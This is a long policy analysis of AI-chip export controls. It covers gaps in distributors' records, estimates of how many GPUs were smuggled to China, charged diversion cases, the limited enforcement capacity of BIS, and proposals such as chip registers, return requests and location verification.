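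Sellers of cheap components have a reasonable excuse. The industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year, and a distributor can hardly investigate the final user of every microcontroller. The excuse is weaker for GPU servers. The boards in Hao Global's first order from Lenovo cost about $180,000 each, so a phone call or site visit would add almost nothing to the price.

### No penalty yet over diverted GPUs

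Through 16 November 2026, BIS had announced no penalty against a distributor or server maker over diverted GPUs. Its table of administrative cases for fiscal 2025 contains none either. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the announcements leave out some smaller settlements, such as Exyte's. BIS also sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025 without naming the recipients in its annual report, so a GPU seller could have received one privately. (Hao Global sold GPUs too, but it pleaded guilty as a smuggler, not as a supplier that someone had deceived.)

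One explanation is that the sellers did what the law requires and criminals lied to them. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The failed Thai orders support this explanation, since a chip maker's inquiry stopped the first of them. The Super Micro case partly supports it, because compliance staff there held suspicious orders, but a senior executive allegedly helped to get around the staff.

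The other explanation is that the standard requires too little. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors the grey market in chips, says the industry's compliance culture has fallen behind because "the money is just too good". Thomas has a commercial interest in saying so, because his firm sells monitoring, but Lenovo's sales to Hao Global are hard to explain any other way. If a seller can supply thousands of GPUs to a company in vacant offices and still say it met its obligations, either it is wrong about those obligations or they are too weak.

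The absence of penalties is little help in choosing between these views, because BIS cases take years. Applied Materials settled about three and a half years after its last violation. If BIS moves at the pace of that case and Avnet Asia's, a settlement over the servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would come between late 2028 and spring 2031. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop.

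Super Micro looks more exposed to liability than Lenovo. Lenovo sold to a company in Texas, so BIS would probably have to show that Lenovo knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, where the boards were going. Super Micro delivered its servers abroad, and prosecutors say that one of its founders knew the real destination. If they prove it, BIS could argue that the company knew too, as it argued about Avnet Asia. Super Micro could reply that its compliance department had tried to stop the orders, which Avnet Asia's manager did not do.

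BIS has not charged Super Micro with anything over these servers. The SEC sent the company a second subpoena in April 2026, and in May the company was conducting an internal investigation. If BIS brought a case over the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China that spring, the maximum civil penalty would be about $1 billion, four times what Applied Materials paid.

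## Sales the records miss and estimates of how many chips are diverted

The prosecutions described so far mostly involve data-center GPUs in orders worth millions of dollars. Many other GPUs are sold in transactions that the export rules hardly cover. Any record of those buyers exists because the seller needed it to collect payment, charge the right tax or handle returns.

### Coverage by type of sale

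| Type of sale | Buyer record the EAR require | What the seller usually has anyway | Does it name the end user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming card sold in a US shop or online | None in practice | Receipt; for online orders, also an account and a delivery address | Often for online orders, seldom for cash sales |
| GPUs sold to a US business | Uncertain, unless the seller knows they will be exported | Order, invoice, credit file, delivery address | Yes if the buyer keeps them, usually not if it resells them |
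| Exported card below the performance thresholds | Ordinary export papers, usually with no licence or end-user statement | Invoice and shipping papers | Seldom, if the buyer is a wholesaler |
| Second-hand GPU sold within the US | None in practice | The dealer or online marketplace has its own customer's details; the original distributor has only the first sale | Sometimes, but not in the distributor's files |
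| Any sale past its retention date | None | Whatever the company has not deleted | No better than when the file was new |

A distributor knows even less about who uses a gaming card than about who uses a server, because it sells cards in bulk to shops and online retailers and its invoices name those firms. The retailer's records are better, at least for online orders, because whoever placed the order had to give a name and an address.

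Sales to businesses produce more records. A distributor normally opens a credit account for a new reseller and collects its company details and bank references. If the reseller pays no sales tax because it is buying for resale, the distributor also keeps a resale certificate, which is a fairly clear sign that the buyer is not the end user.

Two sales practices can reveal a reseller's customer. Resellers often ask a distributor to ship directly to the customer to avoid handling the goods twice, which gives the distributor the customer's address. Manufacturers also commonly offer a discount on a large deal if the reseller names the customer. These practices mainly identify the customers of honest resellers. Hao Global sent a courier to collect its boards rather than having the distributor ship them, and a smuggler can forgo the discount or invent a customer to get it.

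Cards below the thresholds are still subject to the EAR, so an exporter must keep records of those exports. Nvidia designed one such card, the RTX 4090 D, for the Chinese market. Its TPP is about 4,700, just under the limit of 4,800. An American distributor could send a container of them to a Chinese wholesaler without a licence, unless the buyer or intended use required one, and might never learn who bought the individual cards.

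Second-hand sales will probably matter more as data centers replace the GPUs they bought in 2022 and 2023. The original distributor's packing list may still connect a serial number to the first owner, who can then say which dealer took the old machines. After that, an investigator has to trace the chips from one dealer to the next. This gets harder with time because companies tend to keep accounting entries longer than emails, and the emails are more likely to mention the real user.

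### Looking for small holdings

If someone bought 96 RTX 4090s, four from each of 24 American retailers, each retailer would see only a customer buying four cards. The cards' combined TPP would be about the same as that of four H200 servers with 32 GPUs in total, though they would be far worse for training a large model because they have less memory and much slower connections to one another.

To find this buyer, an investigator would need sales data from every large retailer, since nobody knows in advance which 24 to ask. The investigator would then have to match names and addresses, which the buyer could easily vary. Most of the other people in the data would have bought one card to play games.

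Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods for checking chip exports could later help monitor international agreements on AI. Distributors' files could give monitors a useful first list of companies that bought data-center GPUs by the hundred, but would hardly help them find a large number of small holdings.

Even for big buyers, the list would go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald note that licence applications and customs filings show the total a site has received over time, which may differ from what it holds now. The EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log.

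### Estimates of the number diverted to China

Because the records do not show who ends up using the chips, researchers have had to estimate diversion from news reports, court papers and online advertisements. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

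The paper models two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers from server builders or chip makers, and divert some of them. The model repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, to produce a range of estimates for the total number of chips diverted.

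CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable", which seems right because traders can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several traders can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, published the most detailed update, *Diversion and resale*, in April 2026. The group estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of 8-bit computing power in one H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two and an older A100 as about a third. In physical chips, the median is about 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to 1.09 million.

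Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions:

- For diversion, it listed alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total for claims that might be false or exaggerated, and then increased it for cases nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- For resale, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The median was about 700,000.

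The model's resale inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, they range from 38 to 150 sellers and generally from 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, got a similar result. Epoch AI puts his cumulative estimate at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates rely on work by CNAS. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the later estimates probably contain part of the same error.

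Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia.

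The gap could also have innocent causes. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian server shipped through Hong Kong can appear in one set of figures and not the other. The figures also include servers without restricted GPUs.

Direct counts are much smaller. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its totals are minimums and are of little use for estimating the overall number.

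Newer reporting on Megaspeed could raise or lower the estimates. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes those 50,000, which make up almost two-fifths of the list's total computing power. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. However, two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited reported that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

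Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on accounts from two people, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That one network would account for half of Epoch AI's median estimate. It is unclear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

None of these estimates covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

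### Nvidia's view of the scale

In October 2026 Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The article was about 32 chips that an Israeli security firm had detected in China Telecom's network but could not physically locate.

Jensen Huang conceded under oath in a closed session with House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks's account in Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later, Huang told the Senate that smuggling happens. In his written statement to the Senate, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

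Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips equals roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, because China has only about 10 per cent of the world total, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The phrase "a drop in the bucket" is defensible if the diverted chips are compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales. The comparison with China's computing power is more relevant, though, because the export controls are meant to limit China's supply.

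### Charged cases against the estimates

The value of the goods in criminal cases gives a rough idea of how much of the estimated diversion prosecutors have reached. Converting that value to a number of chips requires a price per GPU, and $31,000, including a share of the server, is reasonable. The 56 chips C4ADS found cost about $30,400 each, and Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 each.

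The low count in the table includes only goods that prosecutors say reached China. The available figures for ALX are less informative, so the low count uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 1,600 H100s. The high count adds everything bought through the alleged schemes in the Super Micro and Singapore cases.

| Case | Low count | High count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro and Company-1 | $510 million | $2,500 million |
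| Singapore fraud charges | $0 | $390 million |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million | $300 million |
| Hao Global and the linked warehouse network | $50 million | $50 million |
| ALX Solutions | $50 million | $50 million |
| Janford Realtor | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $913 million | $3,293 million |
| GPUs at $31,000 each | About 29,000 | About 106,000 |

The charged cases account for between 6 and 23 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 physical chips. This share depends less on the assumed price per GPU than on what is counted. The high count would be 28 per cent of the median at $25,000 per GPU and 18 per cent at $40,000.

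Several overlaps could inflate the total. Gong and Yuan's goods came through the same network as Hao Global's, so they have no row of their own. The $390 million for the Singapore transactions here combines two Epoch AI entries, of $140 million and $250 million. Shao's alleged orders may already be part of the $2.5 billion. The total excludes the failed Thai orders because nothing shipped. The 74 servers from Keelung would add only 592 GPUs.

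Most of the values are still allegations, and they cover slightly different periods. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, while the alleged ALX exports began in 2022 and some of Earthmade's may have been in 2026.

Epoch AI used several of the same cases to make its estimate and assumed that about 25 per cent of diversion comes to light. The 23 per cent largely reproduces that assumption, so it does not measure the share of smuggling that the authorities catch.

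### What the prosecutions can't measure

Prosecutions show how the detected schemes worked, but not how often screening stops smugglers, because nobody knows how many tried. If smugglers made 100 attempts to buy GPUs for China, sellers might refuse 80 and investigators might later catch five of the 20 that succeeded. Or sellers might refuse ten and investigators might catch five of the 90 that succeeded. Court records would show five prosecutions in either case, though screening stopped eight times as many attempts in the first.

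Counting refusals would help only a little, even if sellers had to report them. If a smuggler were refused three times and then bought the chips on the fourth attempt, screening would appear to have worked 75 per cent of the time.

The known cases are probably also unusual. Large schemes attract more attention than small ones, and American prosecutors can more easily reach people and records in the United States. Many of the defendants discussed their plans in messages that investigators later read. A group that bought 16 GPUs at a time and wrote nothing down would be much less likely to appear in court. Press reports are skewed differently, because reporters mostly find Chinese sellers who advertise.

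A rough version of Epoch AI's calculation shows how much depends on the undetected part. Its list of alleged diversions comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed ones, the midpoints of the ranges it uses, brings this to 191,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves 153,000. The next step is to divide by the share of diversion that has been detected:

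| Share detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model has a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of the uncertainty. There is little evidence for that guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), and gives the upper end of its detection-rate range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note.

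It is still fairly safe to conclude that smuggling is substantial. Even the low end of Epoch AI's overall range is 290,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese resale market is separate evidence that banned chips arrive in large numbers. But the estimates cannot show whether distributors' checks stop most smuggling attempts or hardly any.

### How many checks BIS can make

Checks on a random sample of exported GPUs would give a much better estimate of the diversion rate, but BIS has limited capacity. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, on all kinds of goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 1,600. BIS does not give the number of officers in its enforcement summary. If there were 20, each would have done about 80 checks.

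Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made fewer than one such check for every 500 applications. This low rate matters more now that the November rule has brought more GPU sales into the licensing system. In most cases BIS will presumably judge the end user from documents and databases, as the seller does. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, before applications under the November rule began to arrive.

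BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025. These actions can stop a server before it leaves the United States, but officials need a reason to single out that shipment.

BIS had a small budget for the task. When CNAS published its paper in June 2025, BIS had $191 million a year for all its work, including about $55 million for export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House had asked for $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, an increase of 64 per cent.

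According to Gerut, Congress approved a smaller increase of $44 million, along with new positions and provision for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. An officer in Taiwan would be well placed to look into servers like those in the Super Micro and Keelung cases. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut reports would double the export-control workforce. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties.

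More investigators should also produce more cases. Indictments for all kinds of goods from BIS's work rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. If GPU prosecutions rise in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from more smuggling and how much from more investigators.

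## Proposals to make the records follow each chip

BIS completes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year, so most proposals for following GPUs after a sale rely on the seller, the buyer, an outside auditor or the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year, and rate how reliably each would detect a violation, based on their own judgment rather than tests. They consider three kinds of opponent: a well-funded buyer linked to a state, a company that buys through shell firms, and a broker that exists to resell to forbidden destinations. A "high" rating means that all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means that one with moderate resources could do so alone.

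The table lists the methods most directly relevant to sellers' records. It also includes a chip register, which the two researchers recommend but do not rate.

| Proposal | New information | Who would collect it | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing sampled chips through documents | Whether the papers for a chip agree from the maker to the data center | Seller, auditor or BIS | Low |
| Enhanced customer checks | Owners, directors and sites of high-risk buyers | Seller or auditor | Medium |
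| Audits of customer checks | Whether the seller really made them | Auditor, then BIS | Medium |
| Return requests | Whether a particular chip is still in the country | BIS, through US embassies | High |
| Register of serial numbers | The declared holder of each chip | BIS | None |
| Location checks | Roughly where a running chip is | Chip maker | High |

The auditors would need accreditation from BIS, which has no system for granting it.

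### Tracing a sample of chips through the paperwork

An auditor would pick some exported chips at random and ask for every document about them. The auditor would first check whether the licence, customs filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement list the same parties, quantities and destination, then compare them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already trace goods in a similar way. Language models could do much of the reading, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS build an online platform where companies would upload the documents.

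In the New York warehouse case, this comparison would have shown that the customs filings gave Toronto as the destination while the bill of lading named a consignee in Hong Kong. But the auditor would first have had to pick that shipment, which the filings listed as adapters.

The rating is low mainly because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. It is also impractical to follow a chip through several resellers, since the first seller is usually not liable for later sales and foreign companies need not open their files. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit the method to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which leaves out most of what distributors sell. The method would not have helped much with Super Micro's direct sales to Company-1 either, because the servers did arrive where the papers said.

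Forgery also means auditors have to sample more chips. If one exported chip in 100 is diverted, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. But if the auditor recognises false papers only one time in five, the chance of detecting any diverted chip in that sample falls to about 45 per cent. Raising it back to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 1,500.

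### Closer checks on buyers, and audits of the checks

Enhanced customer checks would apply to orders that BIS defines as high-risk, for instance because they don't fit the buyer's business. The seller would collect the buyer's registration number, its ownership structure with percentages, the names of its directors and large shareholders, and the address where the chips will run. Commercial software would then search corporate filings for links to listed companies. Careful distributors already do much of this, but under the proposal the seller would also send BIS a form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags. The government would then hold a record that now usually stays in the seller's files.

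The software can be only as accurate as its data, which is one reason for the medium rating. It also works only before the sale. It probably would not have flagged Hao Global's ownership, since the company belonged to a businessman near Houston.

A related check compares the buyer's declared use with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in a suitable trade. An honest supplier could still use it to catch an obvious mismatch like Janford Realtor's.

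These checks would burden small resellers most, because a firm that sells a few servers a year can't spread the cost of ownership software over thousands of orders as a large distributor can. BIS could protect resellers' trade secrets by letting them send their customers' names directly to the government instead of to the distributor.

Sellers are already complaining about delay. International Computer Concepts is an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said honest customers there who had passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November 2026 chip rule (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He did not yet know whether he would lose sales because of it, and he supported safeguards that kept out bad buyers.

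To find out whether sellers make the checks, BIS could require an audited report on every customer that buys more than a set number of restricted chips in 12 months. The reports would use a standard format, so that a computer could compare them with licences and customs filings and flag any large customer that has no report. BIS officers would read only the high-risk cases. BIS would need fewer staff this way, though it would still have to accredit and monitor the auditors. The seller or the buyer would presumably pay for the audit, and prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An auditor whose income depended on its accreditation would have some incentive to be strict.

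A smuggler could stay under the threshold by splitting orders. If the threshold were 100 chips, five front companies could each buy 96. The computer would compare reports with export records, but Lenovo's first sale to Hao Global was domestic, so the export records would not have included it. Extending the duty to domestic sales would close this gap, but it would also create paperwork for thousands of American businesses that never export anything.

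### Asking for a chip back

Prosecutors say auditors in the Super Micro case counted replicas. A return request would avoid that problem because BIS would choose a serial number at random and tell the owner to send that particular GPU to the nearest US embassy, consulate or Commerce Department office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established courier. Staff there would check the GPU and send it back. If the GPU arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

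A few requests can reveal a large diversion. At least a fifth of what Company-1 bought, by value, allegedly went to China within weeks in spring 2025. If a fifth of a buyer's GPUs are gone, the chance that ten chosen at random are all still there is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With 20, it is about 1 per cent.

The burden on an honest data center would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 GPUs would already swap out nine a year and would only have to send two more to an embassy. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. At the average price Hao Global agreed to pay, 50 spares would cost about $1.15 million. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such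 as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The high rating looks slightly generous. The flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so within 48 hours a smuggler could pull a GPU out of a server in China, carry it to Malaysia and hand it to a courier. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky, which is some deterrent, and a 24-hour deadline would make it harder. A smuggler could also put the expected serial number on a different GPU. To rule that out, embassy staff would have to install the GPU in a working server and read the identity stored inside it.

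Foreign law is another obstacle. BIS could make returns a condition of a licence, but many GPUs already abroad went there without one. Beijing might forbid owners of H200s in mainland China to comply.

Where a return isn't practical, an auditor can direct a video tour of the data center, telling staff which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a medium rating, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

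### A register of chips and their holders

BIS can't ask for a chip by serial number unless it has a list of serial numbers and owners. The idea of such a list is older than the return proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states learned to account for. It proposes that governments monitor shipments, track inventories of chips and verify that owners have decommissioned old ones. This part of the strategy is mainly about terrorists and small rogue states. The paper treats adding a location function to a chip as a well-defined technical job, but enforcing export controls to track chips as an open-ended problem that will need constant adjustment.

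A full register would work roughly like a land registry. The maker would enter each GPU's serial number, and every later seller would report the buyer, the date and the installation address. Owners would also report chips they scrap, move or send for repair. A simpler version would only add serial numbers to the customs filing, much as BIS already requires for some thermal cameras.

In the earlier example of the 64 GPUs, the Texas reseller's invoices did not show which customer received the server later photographed in Shenzhen. The simpler version would show that the server went to Penang. Even the full register might not name Shenzhen, because the Penang company would have to report its own illegal sale. But if the company kept claiming to have the servers, BIS could test that claim with a return request.

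Avellar and Grunewald want the register to include reexports, but doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. They also think the register could help spot contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same chip. Altered labels like those in the New York warehouse would matter less if the register also held the number stored inside each GPU.

Makers already have the serial numbers, so the first entry should be cheap. Later entries would cost more because every reseller would have to scan what it ships and correct its mistakes. Large AI companies would probably object that the register would reveal how much computing power each had and where. The register would also be an obvious target for spies.

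A list of declared chips does not show whether undeclared ones exist. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar point about inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on checks of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the late 1980s.

The register would also list the owner of a rented GPU but not its user. To cover users, the same researchers propose audits of cloud companies, which would report twice a year how much computing each customer had used. The estimate would be the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. The researchers rate these audits "medium". A customer could spread its work over several clouds, so the companies would have to share information with each other.

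### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check can help test whether a chip's paper record is accurate. A server at a known place sends the GPU a message, and the GPU signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The delay limits how far away the GPU can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 5 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

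A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since an operator can delay it on purpose. Making a distant chip look close is harder, but a smuggler might manage it by taking control of the server that sends the messages. The check also doesn't work while a GPU is in a box. But if Super Micro's servers had not replied after delivery, that alone would have been a reason to visit the warehouse.

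Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks highly and estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They can therefore distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but can't distinguish between neighboring warehouses.

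The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Secretary require such a mechanism on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary up to a year and allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a periodic audit need not be a surprise. The objection seems right, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to prepare a warehouse for the inspectors.

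The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia was more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November, Nvidia said its own tracking software was running on more than 100,000 GPUs, which weakened the association's objection.

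The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration in November. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but they had not released the text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

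### Nvidia's new compliance post

Nvidia told shareholders in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer. It did have executives and a board committee responsible for trade compliance (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). On 17 November Nvidia set up a second board committee just for national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts.

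On 30 November Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. All three will report to Jensen Huang, and the compliance officer will also report to the board. Nvidia had earlier planned for that officer to report through a committee. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, the adviser Adrian Balfour says that reporting to both is normal and that what matters is who can hire, fire and pay the officer. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the job to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

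The post by itself creates no new record of who has the chips, but it could address the House lawmakers' complaint that nobody senior was in charge of export compliance. The alleged pressure on Super Micro's compliance staff suggests that the officer will also need the power to stop a sale that other executives want.

The same announcement said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, free software that records where each GPU is and confirms that it is genuine. AsiaOne says the purpose is to let export officials audit the chips. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as an optional tool. It covers only about 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has given no date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays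 a report that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners, which would give them a commercial reason to agree. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approval.

The requirement leaves out cloud companies in the United States and buyers abroad who say they want the GPUs for their own use. A front company could therefore avoid it by not calling itself a cloud provider. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers after delivery, which might catch some of these front companies.

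### Gaming cards sold one at a time

Almost none of these measures would apply to an RTX 4090 bought in a shop. Avellar and Grunewald do not discuss gaming cards, and their methods assume that the buyer is a company with premises to check. Customer checks and audits would apply only above some minimum order size, which would be far more than one card. Return requests would make little sense for someone who uses the card to play games at home.

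Location checks could in principle work on a gaming card if its maker built them in. But home computers are often switched off, and many owners would object to a card that reported where they live. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips that go abroad, so a card sold in Ohio would not need location checks unless somebody exported it.

A register could cover individual cards if retailers had to scan each serial number and report the buyer's name. Somebody who bought four cards from each of 24 shops would then show up as the owner of 96. But a smuggler could get friends to buy the cards, and private owners would have to report every second-hand sale. The government would also hold a very large list of people who play video games, which is a serious drawback if the register finds only a few small clusters.

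A cheaper version would track each card only as far as the retailer. If investigators later found the card in a Chinese data center, they could use its serial number to identify the shop that sold it, and an online shop would probably still have a record of the order.
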